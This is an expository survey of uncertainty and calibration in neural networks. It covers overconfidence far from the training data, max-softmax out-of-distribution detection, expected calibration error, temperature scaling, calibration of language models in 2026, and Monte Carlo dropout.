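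The general proof has the same structure. Multiplying any input, such as the list of pixel values in an image, by a larger and larger factor moves it along a straight line away from zero. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and return to it. There are also finitely many regions, so the line must eventually stay in one. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin. The only exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the highest rate. These make up a negligible share of all directions, provided that no two classes have identical linear functions in the same region. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network will almost always meet this condition.

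Dividing all the logits by a constant, as some detectors do, doesn't help. If the constant is 10, the gap for the 500 kg animal is still 24.7, which gives a confidence above 99.99999%. A different architecture, such as a radial basis function network, would help. Each of its logits is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all of these examples, every function is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and so are the class probabilities.

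The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor needed was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. After they cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, over 98% of the images still got a confidence above 95%. They also adjusted noise images specifically to raise the classifier's confidence. The AUROC of MSP was then below 4% on all four datasets, far worse than guessing, because MSP ranked nearly all the noise as more normal than the real images. The ranking that Hendrycks and Gimpel had found was therefore useful for inputs not chosen to defeat it.

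Hein and colleagues also trained networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise and on the most misleading images close to it. This raised the AUROC on the adjusted noise to at least 99%, but did little for foreign images that resembled the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier shown CIFAR-100 photographs, the AUROC stayed at about 85%.

### Why foreign photographs usually get lower confidence

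MSP reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99% on common image benchmarks, although it might be expected to fail on most foreign images if confidence rises far from the data. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) investigated why in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They point out that the foreign images in these benchmarks are unfamiliar photographs with ordinary pixel values, whereas "far" in the theorem refers to inputs with enormous values.

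They explain the lower confidence on such photographs by noting that the network's later layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes, such as ears or wheels. A foreign photograph usually contains fewer of these features or an unusual combination of them, so it produces weaker activity in the last layer. The logits are then closer together and the probabilities more even. In the cat and dog example, most foreign photographs give the last layer an input closer to the boundary between the classes, and few give it one farther away.

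This also depends on how the network arranges its classes. Ordinary training spreads them evenly around the last layer, which leaves a large region of low confidence between them. When Pearce and colleagues fixed the final weights in worse arrangements, a digit classifier remained about 99.5% accurate but became much worse at detecting pictures of clothing. They also found that runaway confidence caused fewer of the benchmark failures than overlap, where foreign images produce the same last-layer activity as normal ones. No score computed from the last layer can separate images that overlap in this way.

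Other researchers have looked for ways around the theorem. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) applies MacKay's Bayesian approach, which here means placing a bell-shaped distribution over the weights of either the whole network or the last layer alone. Far from the data, uncertainty about the logits then grows along with the logits, and confidence levels off below 1. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in a layer to a standard size. They proved that in infinitely wide networks, a single such layer keeps the average output within a fixed bound for every input. The proof concerns networks that predict a number, and even for a classifier, a bound on the logits would not guarantee low confidence, since logits of 10 and 0 already give 99.995%.

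### MSP against newer methods

Newer detectors usually do better than MSP on foreign inputs, though by less than one might expect after ten years of research. In the 2023 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, MSP had an AUROC of 85% on ImageNet for the easier foreign datasets, compared with 96% for the best method that works on an already trained network. On the harder datasets, the scores were 76% and 78%. That method did much worse than MSP on CIFAR-10, and no method was best in every test.

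The 2026 comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues is a harder test. They collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that show objects from none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that the original annotators had labelled an electric ray. The team ran 21 detectors on eight image classifiers. Results for three of the classifiers appear below. A lower FPR95 is better.

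| Classifier | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, best detector | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 85.8% | 80.2% | 71.8% | 74.2% |
| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 65.0% | 74.4% | 84.2% |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 64.4% | 75.3% | 81.0% |

MSP was not the best detector for any of the eight classifiers. However, the table overstates the advantage of the other detectors, because the best one differs between classifiers and a developer would have to choose one in advance. Even the best detector for each classifier missed most of the foreign images.

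How the network was trained also affects the comparison. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found that improving a classifier's ordinary accuracy was enough to make MSP competitive with specialised methods. Using the largest raw logit worked better still, because softmax discards information about the overall size of the logits. *MARVEL* (2026) presents a training method for medical images in which some classes are rare. MSP was the best detector tested on the resulting networks, with an AUROC of 91% on one dataset, compared with 70% for a detector based on the nearest training examples. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared four ways of training a small network. Standard training, scored by MSP or by the entropy of the probabilities, gave the most consistent detection overall.

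MSP has held up better at predicting errors than at detecting foreign inputs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) found that a simple softmax baseline was the best method overall in a large comparison that included several kinds of shift. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that no advanced score consistently beat the baseline across datasets.

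*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested the idea that a prediction is more trustworthy if it survives small changes to the image, such as slight rotation or blur. Across 201 evaluations, the consistency score was worse than MSP at finding errors on clean images for every family of models. For one group of networks, its AUROC was 5.7 percentage points lower, and it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation. Kalita and Singh explain that a small change can alter the prediction only if the top two logits are already close, which the original output shows. The consistency score did better than MSP at separating clean images from those manipulated to mislead the classifier, with an AUROC of 83% compared with 37%.

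Language models' MSPs can also rank answers usefully without being accurate probabilities. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, gave multiple-choice questions to 14 chat models. The MSPs were consistently miscalibrated, but in the models that did well on the questions, wrong answers tended to have lower MSPs than right ones. More accurate models' MSPs were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but no better calibrated. The researchers improved the models' results by letting them decline to answer when the MSP was below a threshold, which they set using a small amount of labelled data.

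## Overconfident deep networks and temperature scaling

Flagging a model's least confident predictions only requires ranking them correctly, but the probabilities themselves must be accurate when a doctor reads "90%" on a screen or a car weighs its camera against its other sensors. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities when choosing between two classes. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the much deeper networks in use by then were more accurate but far too confident, and that dividing their logits by a single number corrected most of the problem.

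### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A classifier gives each input a predicted class Ŷ and a confidence P̂. If Y is the correct class, perfect calibration means that

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

If a classifier is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be right. Researchers can't check this exactly, because a test set might contain only one prediction with a confidence of 80.37%, so they sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated and below it if the classifier is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may affect very few predictions.

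Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the size of its bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|,

where n is the number of predictions, nₘ is the number in bin m, and acc(m) and conf(m) are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs, and its developers use three bins.

| Confidence bin | Photographs | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
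|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | 10 | 30% | 4 | 40% | 10 points |
| 33–67% | 30 | 50% | 12 | 40% | 10 points |
| 67–100% | 60 | 95% | 45 | 75% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 20, or 16 percentage points. The classifier's overall confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 61%, a difference of only 14 points. The ECE is larger because the classifier is underconfident in the lowest bin, and ECE adds that gap to the overconfidence in the other bins instead of subtracting it.

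### More accurate and worse calibrated

Guo and colleagues compared an old and a new network on the CIFAR-100 photographs. LeNet-5, a five-layer design from the 1990s, mislabelled 45% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.85%. ResNet-110, which has 110 layers, mislabelled 28% but had an ECE of 16.53%. Most of the other image and text classifiers they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

Guo and colleagues then varied one feature of a network at a time. Adding layers to a ResNet, or filters to each layer, raised its ECE. Batch normalization, which rescales the activity inside a network to make training easier, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but made its calibration worse. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving ResNet-110's calibration well after its accuracy had peaked. Developers had been moving towards larger networks, batch normalization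 and less weight decay because these choices improved accuracy. Guo and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the networks learn, though they don't claim to have proved what causes miscalibration.

Training minimises the negative log likelihood, which for each example is −ln of the probability that the network gives the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower this loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of the correct class from 90% to 99% cuts the loss on an image from 0.105 to 0.010. But the network also becomes more confident on new images, including some it gets wrong. If the probability of the correct class on a misclassified image drops from 10% to 1%, the loss rises from 2.3 to 4.6.

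The training curves fit this account. In one run on CIFAR-100, test loss and test error fell sharply when the researchers reduced the learning rate. The loss then rose while the error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting the likelihood but not the classification, so developers who watched only accuracy would have had a reason to continue training.

### Dividing the logits by a temperature

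Platt scaling, a method from 1999, corrects a two-class model by multiplying its logit by one number and adding another, both fitted on held-out data. Temperature scaling is a simpler version for any number of classes. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before softmax. Developers keep the network's weights fixed and choose the T that minimizes negative log likelihood on held-out examples.

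To find it, write β for 1/T and zᵢₖ for the logit of class k on example i, whose correct class is yᵢ. The loss to minimise is

L(β) = Σᵢ [ ln Σₖ exp(β zᵢₖ) − β zᵢ,yᵢ ].

Setting its derivative to zero gives

Σᵢ zᵢ,yᵢ = Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢₖ zᵢₖ,

where qᵢₖ is the probability of class k after scaling. The left side adds up the logits of the correct classes. The right side is what that sum would be on average if the scaled probabilities were true. For an overconfident network the right side is too large, so T has to rise. Guo and colleagues also show that, among all probabilities that satisfy this equation, those from temperature scaling have the highest entropy, which means that they are as uncertain as the equation allows.

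Suppose a two-class model always gives its chosen class a logit of 2.94 and the other class a logit of 0. Its confidence is always 95%, but it is right only 80% of the time. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T, which changes the confidence to q. At the T that minimizes negative log-likelihood, the average original logit of the correct class (0.8 × 2.94) equals the average expected under the scaled probabilities (q × 2.94), so q must be 80%. That requires a scaled logit of 1.39, so T is 2.94 / 1.39, or about 2.1.

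With three classes and logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0.1 for horse, the temperature has the following effect.

| T | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 10% |
| 4 | 54% | 26% | 20% |

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the classifier's accuracy don't change. In a two-class model, the ranking of predictions by confidence doesn't change either, so temperature scaling makes the probabilities more accurate without making confidence any better at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones.

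Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible methods. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier and offset for each class, while matrix scaling lets every logit influence every other. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. These are the results for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100.

| Method | ECE | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% |
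| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% |

With a hundred classes, matrix scaling has about 10,000 parameters to fit on 5,000 held-out images, so it overfits. Vector scaling could fit a different multiplier for each class, but the fitted multipliers were nearly identical. This suggests that the network was overconfident to about the same degree across classes.

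Temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE on most of the image tests, but other methods sometimes did better on text. It takes a fraction of a second to fit. It assumes that the held-out data resembles the data the model is used on, and Ovadia and colleagues later showed that it can fail badly when the data shifts.

### Proper scoring rules

Expected calibration error (ECE) is an unsafe target to optimize because a model can be calibrated even if it gives every answer the same confidence. Suppose two models each get 90% of 50 easy questions and 50% of 50 hard ones right. Model A assigns 90% confidence to its answers on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, while model B always assigns 70%. Both have an ECE of zero, although only model A's confidence distinguishes the easy questions from the hard ones.

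A proper scoring rule avoids this, because a forecast gets the best expected score only if it gives the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is right and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

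The second term doesn't depend on p, so the best forecast is p = q. In the example, A scores 0.17 and B scores 0.21. The negative log likelihood is also proper, since its expected value, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is lowest at p = q. It penalizes extreme errors much more than the Brier score does, because it is infinite when a forecast gives zero probability to something that happens, while the Brier score can't exceed 1.

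The overconfident networks were trained with a proper scoring rule, but such a rule rewards accurate probabilities only on average over new data. A large network can lower its training loss by fitting the particular images in its training set. Proper scores also combine calibration with accuracy, so a model's Brier score can improve because it answers more questions correctly, even as its calibration gets worse. ECE is useful alongside proper scores because it measures calibration error separately.

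ECE is also hard to estimate. If a calibrated model makes four predictions with 50% confidence, chance alone produces an average gap of about 19 points between confidence and accuracy. With 100 predictions, the average gap is still about 4 points. Bins with few predictions therefore exaggerate miscalibration, while large bins can hide it by averaging overconfident and underconfident predictions together. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that, in one group of image classifiers, the more accurate models looked either better or worse calibrated than the others depending on the number of bins.

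### Newer image networks

Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families to check whether the trend reported in 2017 had continued. Two of the newest designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were highly accurate and well calibrated compared with older networks. Unlike ResNets, neither relies on convolutions, which are small filters that a network slides across an image. Their calibration advantage remained after temperature scaling, so it wasn't only due to differences in average confidence.

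Model size had a smaller effect than the 2017 results suggested. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images but better calibrated on heavily distorted ones. The amount of training data didn't explain the difference between families either. Increasing one ResNet's pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images left its ECE after temperature scaling at about 1.85%. The researchers suspect that architecture matters most, though they didn't identify which part of it.

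This doesn't contradict the measurements of Guo and colleagues, but it limits the conclusion. Convolutional networks of about 2017 were overconfident, but a network can be more accurate without being worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues also asked whether a developer should prefer a more accurate model or a better calibrated one, assuming the developer could send low-confidence cases to a person at a fixed cost. In the pairs they tested, the more accurate model was cheaper unless people handled more than about 70% of the cases. Those differences in calibration were small, so the result doesn't justify ignoring an ECE of 16%.

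### How post-training changes language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, so researchers can measure its calibration on multiple-choice questions from the probabilities of A, B, C and D. They can also prompt it to state its confidence in words, but this stated confidence may differ from those probabilities.

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the model was well calibrated on such questions after pretraining, in which it learned to predict text. Post-training, which turned it into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, made its calibration much worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar effect when it compared six models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage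 points, but ECE rose by 13.1. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If a model's probabilities for its likelier outputs were too high overall, scaling them down would reduce its training loss, so by the end of training this correction should reduce the loss very little. The correction resembles fitting a temperature, except that it happens during training.

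Kalai and colleagues attribute what happens afterwards to how developers evaluate models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.05, compared with zero for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. Developers who select models by their scores will therefore favour those that guess.

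They propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right scores an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering, so it should abstain. A version of the argument appeared in Nature in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

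Right-or-wrong grading explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence. A model graded this way could answer "30 September", add that it was only 5% sure, and lose nothing, so it has no incentive either to report its confidence accurately or to exaggerate it. An experiment in *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) is consistent with this. Training that rewarded only correct answers preserved accuracy but left calibration much worse than the full method, which also rewarded calibration. Rewarding only calibration produced a low ECE but clearly reduced accuracy.

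Some loss of calibration may be desirable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that a model whose probabilities match its training text will invent some facts, even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training can teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead, but the model then imitates the text less faithfully. This kind of calibration concerns how often a model produces a statement, whereas a user wants to know how often its answers are right.

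### Calibration in the models of 2026

Developers now publish little about calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) looked at reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the evidence comes from outside researchers who ask models to state their confidence.

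On average, the models are still overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, which stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The error depended strongly on difficulty, with most models underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on hard logic questions. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, they gave an average probability of 34%, but the true figure from US life tables was under 10%. Across all margins, models designed to reason at length had an average ECE of 3.7% on this test, compared with 15% for ordinary chat models.

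The best models do well on multiple-choice questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) has 200 private questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random among the four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than this guessing baseline, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small but recent model, which scored 0.367. Brier scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration.

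Calibration is worse on harder questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard covers 2,500 expert-level questions and reports a calibration error that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, so its figures aren't directly comparable with ECE. When the test was first published, models scored below 10% with calibration errors above 80. By November 2026 the top model scored 55% with a calibration error of 39. The next two models both scored about 46%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51, so something other than accuracy must explain the difference.

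The exam's design probably makes models look more overconfident than they usually are, because its organisers kept only questions that earlier leading models had failed. Some of the exam's own answers were also wrong. When *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected or replaced faulty questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 48% and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49.

In Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, models read values from charts and answered simple questions about them. GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98% and was right 97% of the time, so it looks well calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated 98% but was right only 84% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 stated 89% and was right 97%. A model that always states about 98% will look calibrated on any test where it answers nearly every question correctly, so an easy test can't show whether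 its confidence would fall on a harder one.

For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance on each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model settled nine of them, with computer-checked proofs.

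| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The average forecast was 62%, but the model solved 10% of the problems. The ECE was 51%, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every problem. The AUROC was still 71%, so the forecasts would have helped a mathematician decide which problems to give the model first. Plaut and colleagues had found the same pattern in chat models.

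The selection of problems exaggerates the gap. When a model selects problems that it forecasts it can solve, many of those forecasts will be too high, and the experiment excluded every forecast below 50%. Temperature scaling couldn't correct these forecasts, because dividing a logit by a positive number can't move a probability from above 50% to below 50%. Platt scaling could, because it also adds an offset, but fitting it would require results from many similar problems.

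Another option is to train a model to predict its own accuracy, though what it learns may not transfer to new subjects. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models this way, using factual multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their true accuracy. In other domains, it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer, so a model that makes the same mistake every time would remain confident in it.

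## Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input, so it can't reveal when an input is unlike the training data. A Bayesian neural network might, because it bases each prediction on many possible settings of the weights. Settings that all fit the training data should produce similar predictions on familiar inputs, but their predictions may differ on unfamiliar ones. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally infeasible for a deep network, but in 2015 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge argued that engineers who trained with dropout, a common method for reducing overfitting, were already approximating it.

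### Averaging over the possible weights

The calculation starts with a prior p(w), the probability of each setting of the weights w before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

Here p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the answers in the training data. To predict the answer y for a new input x, the network averages over the posterior:

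p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Suppose there are only three possible settings, A, B and C, and all are equally probable at first. The training labels have a probability of 0.008 under A, 0.002 under B and zero under C, so the posterior probabilities are 80%, 20% and zero. If A gives a new photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat and B gives it 40%, the Bayesian prediction is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

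p(D) is hard to compute because it adds up the probability of the data over every possible setting of the weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, a small digit classifier with 500,000 weights would have 2^500,000 settings, a number with about 150,000 digits.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), such as a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjusts q to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Computing it seems to require the posterior, but Bayes' rule gives

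KL(q ‖ posterior) = KL(q ‖ prior) − E[ln p(D | w)] + ln p(D),

where E is the average over weights drawn from q. The troublesome p(D) doesn't depend on q, so it makes no difference to which q is best. The rest of the formula favours weights that fit the data and penalises q for moving away from the prior.

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, minimised this cost with ordinary gradient descent. Their method, Bayes by Backprop, stores a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every weight. At each training step it draws each weight as μ + σε, where ε is random noise, then adjusts μ and σ to reduce the cost. In a small regression test, the network's predictions spread out where there was no training data, while an ordinary network stayed confident. On the MNIST digits, a large version had a 1.32% error rate, against 1.36% for dropout and 1.88%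 for ordinary training. With a plain bell-curve prior, however, the error rate rose to 2.04%. The method also doubles the number of parameters, and each training step took about twice as long as with dropout.

### Dropout training as variational inference

Dropout switches off a random selection of units for each training example, so that no unit can rely too heavily on particular others. Engineers normally switch all the units back on when training ends and scale the weights to compensate. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) reinterprets the random switching as variational inference.

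Let M be the matrix of trained weights in one layer, and let p be the chance of keeping each unit. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting one column of M to zero, so every dropout pass uses a random weight matrix

W = M · diag(z), where each entry of z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

These random matrices form a distribution q, whose adjustable parameters are the entries of M. Fitting q requires the average of ln p(D | w) over all possible masks. Gal and Ghahramani estimate it from a single random mask per training example, which gives the usual training loss with dropout. With a bell-curve prior, the KL term is approximately a constant times the squared size of the weights, which is weight decay. After rescaling, the whole cost is

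(1/N) Σₙ loss(example n, mask n) + λ‖M‖²,

where N is the number of training examples and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. This is the quantity that engineers already minimise when they train with dropout and weight decay. The formal result concerns deep Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, and it holds for networks of any depth.

The argument shows that dropout training searches for the best approximation to the true posterior among distributions formed by randomly setting columns of M to zero, but it doesn't show that the best of these is close to the posterior. Most later criticism concerns this missing step.

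### Sampling at test time

To get an uncertainty estimate, Gal and Ghahramani leave dropout on after training and run the network T times on the same input. This is Monte Carlo dropout. If ŷₜ is the output of run t, the prediction and its variance are

mean ≈ (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − mean²,

where 1/τ is the variance of the noise in the data.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and five runs with dropout on give 18, 26, 20, 24 and 22 metres. The mean is 22 and the average of the squares is 492, so subtracting 22² leaves a variance of 8. If the noise has a variance of 1, the total variance is 9, and the prediction is 22 metres with a standard deviation of 3. With dropout off, the network would output a single distance, probably near 22 metres, with no measure of spread.

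Gal and Ghahramani compared this method with two specialised Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets. Dropout had the highest log-likelihood on all ten, meaning it gave the most probability to the true values, and its error was the lowest or tied for lowest on nine. The results below compare dropout with probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), the stronger of the other two methods, on four of the datasets.

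| Dataset | Error, PBP | Error, dropout | Log-likelihood, PBP | Log-likelihood, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete strength | 5.67 | 5.23 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Protein structure | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 1.02 | 1.11 | −1.63 | −1.55 |

Sampling may explain only part of dropout's good results. On the Boston data, the same network with a dropout rate of zero had an error of 3.07 and a log-likelihood of −2.59, so a carefully tuned ordinary network nearly matched PBP. These tests also used random splits of each dataset, so the test data resembled the training data.

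The evidence on unfamiliar inputs consisted mostly of plots. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extended the predictions far beyond the data. Ordinary dropout predicted an absurd value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also got the value wrong, but the spread of its predictions widened away from the data. That spread stayed bounded, however, when the network used tanh units instead of ReLUs, because tanh levels off for large inputs. The network's uncertainty far from its data therefore depended partly on the choice of activation function, which engineers usually make for other reasons.

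For classification, Gal and Ghahramani rotated a handwritten 1 through twelve positions and ran a digit classifier 100 times on each. The classifier labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. On the two it labelled 5, the softmax outputs varied greatly between runs, which would be a good reason to ask a person for the label. The example is clear, but it covers only one digit and gives no detection rate.

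### Separating noise from ignorance in images

Kendall and Gal (2017) applied the method to road scenes and depth estimation in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*. They open with a Tesla crash in May 2016, the first fatal crash involving an assisted driving system. They write that the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They argue that if the system had given this prediction a high uncertainty, the car might have made a better decision and probably avoided the crash.

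Their network estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise, by producing two outputs for each pixel i: a prediction ŷᵢ and a variance σᵢ². For D pixels with true values yᵢ, the basic training loss is

(1/D) Σᵢ [ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) + ½ ln σᵢ² ].

Training requires no uncertainty labels for the pixels. If a distance is wrong by 4 metres, a predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 8, a variance of 16 gives 1.9 and a variance of 100 gives 2.4. The loss is lowest when the variance matches the expected squared error. Predicting a large variance for noisy pixels also reduces their influence on training. In their experiments, Kendall and Gal used a version of the loss with absolute instead of squared errors, which usually worked better.

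For epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, they use Monte Carlo dropout. The total variance over T runs is

(1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ)² + (1/T) Σₜ σₜ².

The spread of the predictions is the epistemic part, and the average of the predicted variances is the aleatoric part. In the example with five distances, the epistemic part is 8. If the five runs also predict variances of 1, 2, 1, 4 and 2, the aleatoric part is 2 and the total is 10. For classifiers, Kendall and Gal add noise of a learned size to the logits and average the resulting probabilities.

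Accuracy on the CamVid road scenes improved slightly. The score for labelling each pixel, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, rose from 67.1 to 67.4 with aleatoric uncertainty, 67.2 with epistemic uncertainty and 67.5 with both. For safety, it matters more whether epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images. The table shows the average variances for depth models trained on some or all of the Make3D dataset and tested on either Make3D or indoor photographs from the NYUv2 dataset.

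| Training data | Test images | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.51 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.52 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.49 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.39 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.46 | 4.87 |

Epistemic variance fell with more training data and rose on the foreign images, while aleatoric variance hardly changed. But the model trained on all the data had lower epistemic variance on foreign images (4.87) than the model trained on a quarter of the data had on familiar ones (7.73). Developers would therefore need a new alarm threshold for each model. These averages also don't show how many foreign images a threshold would catch.

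Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separated less cleanly in classification. When Kendall and Gal tested a CamVid-trained model on indoor scenes, epistemic variance rose almost ninefold, but the aleatoric measure also more than doubled, although they conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on such inputs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cautions that both measures only approximate the true uncertainties and that researchers have to test how close the approximations are.

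The method was also far too slow for the car in the opening example. The network took 150 milliseconds per image, and Kendall and Gal report that 50 dropout runs often made such networks 50 times slower. At that rate, one image would take about 7.5 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels over 200 metres in that time. Kendall and Gal left real-time epistemic uncertainty to future research and did not test whether dropout would have flagged the trailer.

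### Osband's objection

In 2016 Ian Osband, a reinforcement learning researcher, objected that dropout is a poor approximation to a posterior. A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, but the dropout rate does not depend on the data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) gave a short proof of this problem in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Repeating every training example a thousand times leaves the average loss unchanged at each setting of the weights. If the regularisation and dropout rate also stay the same, the best weights and the spread of the outputs don't change either. They concede that the case is somewhat contrived.

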